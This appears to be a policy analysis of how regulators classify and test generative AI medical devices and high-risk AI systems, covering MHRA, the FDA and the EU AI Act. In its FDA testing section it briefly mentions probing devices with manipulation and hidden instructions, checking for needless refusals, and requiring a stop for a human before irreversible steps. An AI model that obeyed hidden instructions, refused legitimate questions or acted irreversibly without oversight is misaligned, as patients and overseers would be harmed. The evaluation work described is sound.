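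A maker that changes a device's purpose may need a new conformity assessment. According to the workshop report, broader diagnostic claims, more influence over clinical decisions or greater autonomy may each amount to a new purpose. The change could also move the device to another risk class and give its maker more duties after the sale. If the clinic's vendor let the assistant send patients to hospital without consulting a nurse, for example, the old assessment would probably no longer be enough. Some smaller updates can go through the maker's ordinary change controls.

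Under the EU's computer security scheme, a software change is assessed by how far it affects what the certificate assures. Checking only whether the stated purpose has changed is easier, but it can miss changes in performance. Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying language model without changing the stated purpose. The patients, the nurse and the task stay the same, but the assistant may now miss messages that the old version caught. The vendor has to repeat the tests to find out.

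### The case of the blank wristbands

If the maker's words alone decided whether a product was a medical device, a company could change the product's status by changing the words. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with part of this problem on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case about plastic wristbands.

Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a dispute over whether blank wristbands were medical devices. In June 2023 the company Diagramm Halbach sold a German nursing service two types of wristband made by Zebra Technologies, on which staff could print a patient's name, a number or a barcode. In its advertising, Zebra said that good wristbands help staff check the "five rights" of medication (the right patient, medicine, dose, time and route) and cited statistics on medical errors.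 A German association against unfair competition thought that the wristbands were medical devices. If they were, Diagramm Halbach should have checked that they had CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. It had not checked, so the association sued it in Bochum, and the court there asked the EU Court how the advertising affected the wristbands' status.

The Court accepted that advertising can help to show a product's intended purpose, but only statements about how people will use the product are decisive. Zebra had said that the wristbands were for identifying patients. Its other claims were background that helped to sell them. According to the law firm Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?*, one of these claims was that medication errors were the third-leading cause of death, which is a reason to care about identification but does not make it a medical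 use.

The Court also held that the maker's presentation of a product is not conclusive. To be a medical device, a product must objectively be able to perform one of the medical functions listed in the Regulation. A wristband identifies a patient, as a name badge would, so it "has no direct influence on diagnostic or therapeutic activities", according to the judgment, as quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026).

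The association had also relied on *Snitem*, a 2017 judgment on software that used a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The Court had held that such software can be a medical device because it gives doctors information that helps them treat the patient. The blank wristbands processed no data and gave clinicians no new information. Software that only stores, collects or transmits data is likewise not a medical device, even if a hospital depends on it.

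Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) describes the judgment's function test as correcting exaggerated medical claims and also stopping makers from escaping the Regulation by leaving out any mention of a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, agrees that removing medical language will not take a real device outside the law. This seems to go further than the case required. The wristbands had medical-sounding advertising and no medical function, so the Court did not have to decide about a product that has a medical function but is advertised without mentioning it. Osborne Clarke also writes that a device needs both a medical function and a medical purpose shown by its maker's statements. If so, a product whose maker states no medical purpose would appear to fall outside the Regulation.

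A court could close much of this gap by reading the maker's description carefully. Software that checks prescriptions for conflicts has a medical purpose even if its maker never calls it "medical". A careful reading seems less likely to cover a general chatbot that can check prescriptions but whose maker says only that it answers questions.

The chatbot also resembles the wristbands in that customers can adapt both after receiving them. The Court gave weight to the wristbands being supplied unprinted, and Sidley notes that the possibility of later printing did not change the Court's conclusion. A clinic that instructs a general-purpose model to sort patients' messages is adapting it, much as a customer adapts a wristband by printing on it. But Sidley thinks the decision offers limited guidance on products that customers adapt, because the Court did not explain what printed information, if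 any, would make a wristband a medical device.

### When a note becomes a recommendation

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes it up for the doctor. Doctors make decisions from these notes, even though the scribe looks like an administrative tool. The MHRA discussed this problem at a workshop on 5 February 2026, as part of its AI Airlock programme, which uses real products to explore how to regulate AI medical devices. Participants included clinicians, regulators, patient representatives, and people from industry and the health service. The workshop report describes their views and "is not an MHRA policy position". It doesn't say how many people held each view, so it is better evidence of where the rules confuse people than of what the rules should be.

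One of the products was TORTUS, a scribe based on a language model. It transcribes consultations, extracts the clinically relevant information and arranges it in notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device. The delegates discussed when such a tool stops documenting decisions and starts helping to make them, but the MHRA report gives no exact point. They said that deeper links with electronic patient records could make errors more severe, and that a mistake about an allergy is worse than many others. They also said that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk when the whole health service uses a product.

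The delegates also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors may stop checking a scribe's notes as it proves accurate, and so miss the errors that remain. This is a problem for any certificate that assumes human review, because doctors may check the notes during the test but not a year later, even though neither the software nor its stated purpose has changed.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on when a scribe counts as a medical device. The guidance represents its current thinking and does not itself create legal duties. A scribe is not a device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, organise the information, draft letters or suggest codes for conditions somebody mentioned, with a clinician reviewing the result. It is a device if it is meant to suggest diagnoses, or to decide which tests a patient needs and order them itself. Roughly, a scribe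 becomes a device when its maker intends it to add medical conclusions to what people said. The TORTUS functions listed in the workshop report seem to fall outside medical device regulation.

Marketing can still make a scribe a medical device. Two of MHRA's nine examples are functionally identical products that summarise consultations. One is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The other is not, because its maker says only that it summarises consultations.

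The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objects to this result. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, it warns that regulators may treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them. It also argues that a summary is never purely administrative, because the software has to judge what is important enough to include. If the scribe leaves out the tight chest, the next doctor to read the note may reach a different diagnosis. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates are also dismayed that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

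The college is right that an omission can influence a decision, but the protection it wants to keep was modest. Scribe suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join an NHS list, and a maker can declare its own product Class I. Workshop delegates worried that companies were benefiting because buyers mistook this self-certification for a mark of quality. But device law also requires makers to monitor their products after sale, a duty it doesn't impose on makers of unregulated scribes. Losing this monitoring seems to matter more, since the errors that worry the college would show up mostly in use. In *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, however, the law firm Bristows welcomes the guidance because earlier uncertainty had delayed the adoption of AI in the NHS.

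The scribe marketed as guiding diagnosis might not count as a medical device in the EU. The Court set aside Zebra's statistics as background, but it could not do the same with this claim, because the claim concerns the product's use. However, the scribe would also have to perform a medical function, and MHRA accepts that the scribe in its example may have only administrative functions. MHRA's guidance applies to Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation, so the same scribe could be a medical device in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland. Bristows notes that the EU has produced no definitive guidance on scribes.

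### Disclaimers and unrestricted chatbots

The workshop's other product was Nu, a health coach based on a language model. Numan, the digital healthcare provider that runs it, presents it as a wellness tool with no medical purpose. Numan planned to let Nu explain customers' blood test results, and wanted to know whether this would make it a medical device. The delegates thought the use of personal medical data was a key factor. Nu might come close to being a medical device if it interpreted somebody's results to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed that it could.

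Many sentences are still hard to classify. The delegates found that current rules do not make clear whether telling a user that she is anaemic, or that she has low iron, counts as direct diagnosis. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt that it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because it left the decision to the user. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the existing guidance that an indicative diagnosis may be enough when the user is a lay person. It is also unreliable for a language model, which can produce either sentence in reply to the same question.

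The delegates wanted the product's actual functions and risks to settle the matter, rather than a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice". MHRA takes a narrower position in its scribe guidance, which says that a general disclaimer cannot show that a product is not a device if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. For example, MHRA counts a scribe as a device if it has an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses, even with a warning that the feature does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk, below designing the danger out or adding other protections.

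A disclaimer changes what the maker has promised, but not the model. The patient with the tight chest gets the same answer with or without a warning underneath. An exclusion in a certificate doesn't change the model either. The clinic's certificate can truthfully exclude children, but a parent can't learn from that what the assistant will do when she writes about her son. If the assistant is supposed to refuse such messages, somebody has to test whether it does.

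Delegates therefore recommended technical guardrails. A maker could restrict replies to predefined uses, disable diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, or direct users to a professional when they describe something dangerous. A certifier can test these limits. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised another possibility, examining generative AI devices in a similar way to clinicians.

But restrictions could also drive users away. Someone who asks Nu what her blood test means and gets a refusal can paste the results into a general-purpose chatbot. Delegates feared that patients would rely less on regulated tools if unrestricted ones gave them the information they wanted. The MHRA report gives no figures on how often this happens, but a company that keeps its product within a tested purpose may lose customers to one that claims no medical purpose and has done no such testing.

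The delegates answered that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. This would also take advice away from people who have no doctor to ask, and MHRA has little power to make it happen because, as Bristows points out, the agency has no jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device. Bristows suggests that MHRA might treat a scribe maker's failure to limit its product as an implied medical claim, which would bring the scribe under device law. If the same reasoning were applied to general-purpose chatbots, almost all of them could count as medical devices.

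The delegates proposed that makers of products close to the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how they prevent it from gradually acquiring medical functions. MHRA would not enforce these statements, but they could still be more useful than disclaimers because outsiders could check them. If Numan declared that Nu never interprets an individual's results, anyone with a blood test could check by asking Nu about theirs. The statements might also help doctors choose a scribe, since *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on the scribes available to UK clinicians, describes a lack of support for checking a product's regulatory status. A clinic could also write the statement into its contract with the vendor, so that it had a remedy if the statement proved false.

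## The FDA's proposal to examine generative AI devices like clinicians

On 18 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested a way to test devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. The FDA would test them somewhat as the medical profession tests doctors, with examinations first, then practice under observation, and further checks later.

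The FDA makes this suggestion in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. The paper is not guidance or policy. The FDA states that it is not proposing to change how it regulates these devices or telling makers what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper about medical AI in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

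### Why testers cannot cover every conversation

Unlike a forehead thermometer, which takes one kind of input, a chat window accepts anything a patient types. FDA (2024) noted in questions for an advisory committee that makers may also intend a generative product to give different outputs for the same input. Testers therefore cannot check every case. The intended use is also hard to limit, since users can go outside it just by typing. A conversation that begins with general information about diabetes may end with advice to skip a dose.

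According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA borrows from medical training because nobody examines doctors on every case they might meet either. Innolitics helps companies get AI devices through FDA review and has argued for some of the same ideas since 2024, so it has a stake in them.

### Two axes of risk

The amount of testing would depend on the device's risk, which the FDA plots on a grid. One axis is what the function does. The lowest level is giving information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. The higher levels are, in order, directing the user to do something, such as seek emergency care, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

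Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would look at an output's substance to judge how strongly it directs the user, so adding "talk to your doctor" would make no difference. Functions for patients might rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients can't check the output. Testers would also follow realistic conversations from beginning to end, because the risk can rise as they go on. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a harm, and so would sending too few people, which is why the clinic's hypothetical certificate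 had two limits.

The law firm WSGR notes that the grid does not settle whether a product is a device, which risk class it belongs to or what evidence the law requires. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that represents device makers and AI developers, complains in it that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. Some outputs are indeed hard to place. "Your risk is 18 per cent" informs the patient, and "See a doctor today" directs her, but "Your risk is 18 per cent, which is high" could count as either.

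The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It wants reviewers to trace how the output leads to a clinical decision, including any check by a qualified person. That seems a better test than the FDA's, but the two would often lead to the same result, because many products for patients have no qualified person checking the output.

### The ten elements of the examination

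In the first stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, testers would test the device on large numbers of cases outside patient care. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Time taken to escalate; false reassurance; too much or too little escalation |
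| Safety | Staying within scope | Response to manipulation and to gradual changes of subject; needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; premature conclusions |
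| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suitability for the reader's health literacy; empathy; coercive language; encouragement of overtrust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
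| Acting with tools | Agentic competence | Planning within safe limits; noticing tool errors; stopping for a human before irreversible steps |

Unit conversions are the same for every device, but whether a question is within scope depends on the device's job. A question about a rash is within scope for a skin clinic's assistant and outside it for an insulin app, so a language model can't be scored on staying within scope apart from the device that uses it. Testers would try to push the device out of its role with emotional appeals or instructions hidden in text it reads, and would also mark it down for refusing questions it should answer. For example, a tester could pose as a mother asking about her son to see how the clinic's assistant responds to questions about children, whom its certificate excludes.

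The communication element depends on who is reading. "Myocardial infarction cannot be excluded" may be accurate and clear to a nurse, but a patient may not realise it means she could be having a heart attack. Testers would have to fail that answer in an app for patients. They would also look for coercive language and for answers that lead people to trust the software too readily.

Subgroup testing matters because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose the clinic's assistant misses 1 per cent of warning signs overall. It might miss 0.5 per cent of those from the nine-tenths of patients who write fluently, and 5.5 per cent of those from the rest. A warning sign from the second group would then be eleven times as likely to be missed.

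Someone has to choose the subgroups, though. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the FDA does not mention neurodivergent users. An autistic patient who describes pain unusually could belong to a group for which nobody has calculated a figure.

The FDA would want graders, whether people or language models, to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. It is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across products. But public benchmarks have known weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, and the questions may not represent the device's real patients.

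Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, raises a more basic problem in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz thinks benchmarking and the clinical stage after it are essentially verification and validation under new names. Makers of ordinary devices derive the pass mark from a specification of what the device must do. The FDA does not discuss how makers should write such a specification for a generative device, a question Lenz suggests should come first. Without one, the maker of the clinic's device could measure needless handovers very precisely and still have no basis for choosing 1 in 5 as the limit.

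### Clinical confirmation and the choice of comparator

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not fully show how a device will perform in use. In an earlier request for comments, according to Medical Device Network, it had already noted that static benchmarks can give a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It therefore describes five methods of clinical confirmation, which become more rigorous and expose patients to the device more as the list goes on:

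1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on past inputs from real patients and may add artificial cases where data are scarce. The clinic's certificate relied on this kind of evidence.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works alongside normal care. Staff record its outputs but do not use them.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school examinations.
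4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge real cases, either blinded or unblinded.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow what happens as people use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Two cheaper methods, testing on old messages and shadow deployment, cannot show how people respond to the device because nobody receives its answers. Patients might describe their symptoms more briefly once they know that software reads them first. Even a prospective study would have to run for some time to detect the reliance bias that worried delegates at the MHRA workshop. The FDA also concedes that these designs may not have enough statistical power for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how large the samples should be.

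Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so testers also need something to compare the device with. The FDA suggests either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus represents the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". The choice can decide the result, because a device can correctly pass one comparison and fail another. Suppose the assistant misses 2 in 100 warning signs, a typical nurse misses 3, and a panel of senior doctors who discuss every message misses 1 in 200. The assistant would do better than the nurse but worse than the panel, and it would fail the clinic's own criterion, which allows fewer than 1 in 100.

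The median clinician seems the fairer comparison when patients would otherwise see a clinician. But at night the clinic's patients would otherwise wait until morning, and a patient with chest pain might choose between the software and a hospital specialist. The median also depends on which clinicians are counted, since the median family doctor and the median cardiologist would read that patient's message differently. Medicine also has no ready-made error limit. Digital Health Insights notes that human clinicians don't face a strict "three strikes" rule.

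### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", and not the language model by itself. This suits alignment's dependence on setting well, because the clinic's assistant and another company's insulin app would each need their own evaluation even if they used the same model. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, advocates of licensing medical AI complain that current review examines the model although the clinical risk arises in deployment. The FDA's proposal would partly address that complaint. But like a Common Criteria evaluation, it would leave out each buyer's own arrangements, such as how quickly the clinic's nurse answers.

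Many device makers will use a model that another company developed and may know little about it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit a master file, which the agency would keep confidential. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for subgroups and any commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application, but it would still have to prove that the device works.

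The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such files useful. A confidential file would help the regulator more than the clinic buying the device, which still couldn't see how the model weighs patients' interests against those of staff.

The developer may also change the model after the device goes on sale, without the device maker's involvement. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let makers notice such changes and respond. Makers could repeat the original benchmarks after a change and compare the results. Innolitics advises them to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. A nightly test could reveal a large change within a day, but only in the kinds of cases it includes. If it contained no messages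 in dialect, the assistant could get worse at understanding them for months without anyone noticing from the test.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual shift in performance as patients, data or software change. The FDA also asks whether automated "supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring.

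Innolitics strongly favours trading some study before sale for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Monitoring continues after launch and can find failures that nobody predicted. This argument is especially strong for a property that depends on the setting, because some settings exist only after the sale.

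But the first patients would bear the extra uncertainty, and monitoring can be slow to find rare failures. Suppose 1 in 100 messages to the clinic describes a warning sign, and independent clinicians review 200 random messages a week. They would see about two warning signs a week and would need almost three years to collect the 300 that the clinic's certificate is based on. They couldn't save time by reading only the messages that the assistant handed over, because any warning signs it missed would be in the other messages. An automated reviewer could read every message, but somebody would have to test it too.

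The trade therefore looks much easier to defend for advice about poison ivy than for advice about chest pain. It may also never happen in practice. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed evidence collected after a device went on sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

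### UpDoc, a narrow device with a conversational front

UpDoc, an FDA-cleared prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, shows how a maker can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the software very little to decide. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency's database entry for application K253281, records that the company applied on 29 September 2025 and received clearance on 23 December. Under the 510(k) procedure, a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and UpDoc's application compared it with d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator.

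A clinician first sets the patient's type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking to UpDoc's conversational agent, and the software uses the clinician's rule to calculate the next instruction. The patient can say anything to the agent, but the app can give only a short list of instructions. According to the clearance documents from the FDA (2025), UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

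FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc marks clinical studies as "not applicable" and never mentions a language model. Its evidence consists of software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared software device to use language models that talk to patients. But after the FDA released its discussion paper, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Perhaps the company and MedTech Dive differ over whether a model that mainly collects data should count.

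The fixed rule protects against an invented dose, but not against a wrong input. If the agent misheard a glucose reading of 150 as 250, the software could follow the clinician's rule correctly and still give the patient too much insulin. The decision summary gives no error rate for the conversation.

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that the company may make without a new application. Every change must preserve the fixed dosing logic and pass all the automated tests. One permitted change is to support other languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, in the instructions and the app, which the plan classifies as an improvement to the user interface. That classification is reasonable for buttons and labels. But if the change extends to the conversation, the agent will have to understand a new group of patients, and its record with English speakers will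 be weak evidence of how well it does so. The plan does provide for further tests with users, depending on the risk.

### Objections to the comparison with doctors

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight, which the grid would broadly provide. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency plans to develop a policy.

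The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants makers to show how a device performs particular tasks in its intended use, where it is unreliable and what remains uncertain, without implying that the device has general or human-like competence. The FDA's elements already depend on the intended use, so the practical difference may be small. But the Chamber is right about the word, because a hospital that read "competent in triage" on a certificate could easily assume that the testing had covered children.

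Examiners can test a doctor on a small sample of cases because human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who can diagnose a rare heart condition will almost certainly recognise an ordinary heart attack. A language model might diagnose the rare condition but miss the heart attack because the patient misspelt "chest", so its success on sampled cases is weaker evidence than a doctor's about how it will handle other cases. The FDA's robustness tests, which use rephrased questions and repeated runs, address part of this problem.

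Some doctors and researchers would take the comparison with clinicians further and license AI systems, as Bressman and three colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. Under their scheme, as Penn LDI summarises it, regulators could suspend or revoke a system's licence and would publish a database of disciplined models. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". In the United States, the states license doctors. The FDA has proposed examinations but not licences for AI devices, but even this has led some legal experts to question its authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

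A licence also identifies someone who must answer for mistakes. A doctor can lose her livelihood over one, a penalty that cannot apply to software. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for higher-risk functions, and developers liable where a system works more autonomously on lower-risk ones. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Supervision is a poor basis for liability in some cases. The clinic's nurse, for example, sees only the messages that the assistant hands over, so she cannot catch the one it missed.

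## The EU AI Act: how the provider's stated purpose sets the legal test

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the method of medical-device law to AI in general. Its heaviest requirements fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what its provider says it is for. The provider is the company that develops a system, or pays someone to develop it, and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. For the clinic's assistant, the vendor is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

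### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose much as device law does, as the use "intended by the provider" in the setting and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Both definitions are in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

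Suppose a company sells a chatbot for drafting letters and emails. A recruiter pastes in forty CVs and asks which five people to interview. Under the Act, this would be misuse even if the recruiter acted in good faith and the advice was excellent, because the term means only that the use departs from the purpose the provider stated.

The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so in law the chatbot's performance is always relative to that purpose. This fits the argument that nobody can judge alignment without naming a purpose and a setting. But the provider defines the purpose. The forty applicants presumably want their CVs read fairly, and that is part of the chatbot's purpose only if the provider includes it.

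### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk class. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the medical device laws, so the clinic's assistant would be high-risk by this route if those laws required an outside body to assess it.

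Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The employment entry includes systems "intended to be used" to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the test again depends on the purpose the provider states. The bank's sales agent would not be high-risk merely because it recommends a credit card, but it would be if its provider also intended it to judge customers' creditworthiness.

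Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from high-risk classification. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the exemption covers systems that do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only organise documents. It does not cover profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's performance at work. Recruitment software could therefore qualify if it only files CVs by date, but not if it ranks the applicants.

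The provider decides which class its own system belongs to, and public authorities can check that decision afterwards.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on sale before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

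A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without any assessment if its provider did not change its design, though few providers of language-model products leave their designs unchanged. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as much the same as a "substantial modification", so replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change if it affected the tool's compliance.

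### What the provider has to show

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must first identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must then evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, check data collected after the sale for further risks, and take measures against them. Recital 65, in the Act's preamble, adds risks that arise from the interaction between a system and its environment. The provider of a tool for choosing office workers would thus have to consider what happens if an employer uses it to choose lorry drivers.

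This duty applies only to high-risk systems. Article 9 does not require the provider of the drafting chatbot to study what recruiters might do with it, however predictable their behaviour is, because the chatbot's stated purpose keeps it out of the high-risk category. The Act therefore does not require a misuse analysis from providers whose products become risky only through misuse.

Providers must test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires the instructions to state that level and how the provider measured it. The instructions must also state the intended purpose, when use or foreseeable misuse may be dangerous, and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

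The Act doesn't say which metric to use, and a provider can choose a flattering one. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A screening tool shortlists 80 of the suitable applicants and 20 of the others. It has made the right decision about 960 people, so its provider can truthfully declare an accuracy of 96 per cent. But a program that rejected everybody would score 90 per cent, and a suitable applicant still has a 1 in 5 chance of losing the job to the tool's mistake. The employer may not mind much, since it has 80 good candidates to interview. (European standards are meant to fill in some of these details.)

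### Who carries out the assessment

Under the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments, the conformity assessment procedure depends on the system's purpose. In the table below, a notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out these assessments for others.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics: hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and others | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
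| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

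A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documents against the Act's requirements and verifies its development process. It then declares that the system conforms and adds the CE mark, but does not receive a certificate.

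For hiring, credit and most of the other uses in Annex III, the Act does not provide for an independent certificate. The 2026 Regulation added to the Act a list of codes under which states designate notified bodies, and the list covers regulated products and biometrics but not hiring. According to the preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers have experience of product safety and these uses involve different kinds of risk. In other words, they thought certifiers were better prepared to judge whether a machine might injure someone than whether software treats people fairly. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses later.

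A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. A new assessment is required sooner if there is a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance are not substantial modifications, much as the FDA let UpDoc's maker plan its changes in advance.

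### One chatbot in three situations

The company in the earlier example sells a chatbot for drafting text. Its website, instructions and contracts all describe drafting letters, emails and reports, and tell customers not to use the chatbot to evaluate people. On this description, the chatbot is not high-risk. The company has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system and mark the text it generates as artificial, but nobody has to test the chatbot on job applications.

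A year later the company advertises the same chatbot, on the same language model, with the slogan "Find your best applicants in minutes". The chatbot is now high-risk because the provider intends it for recruitment, and the exemption does not apply because ranking applicants is profiling. The company must analyse the risks to applicants, choose metrics, test the chatbot against them, write instructions for employers and register the product in an EU database. The company may still do the whole assessment itself.

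In the third situation, the company never advertises the chatbot for hiring, but an employer uses it to screen applicants anyway. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, as this employer does, becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. The original company is then no longer that system's provider. The same happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

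Employers may not notice when this happens to them. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. If Microsoft's policy forbade using Copilot to filter job applications and someone at a company did so anyway, this would count as a fundamental change of purpose for that company. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb". Article 25 sets no minimum amount of use, so it is unclear whether one recruiter filtering forty CVs in an afternoon would count as such a change.

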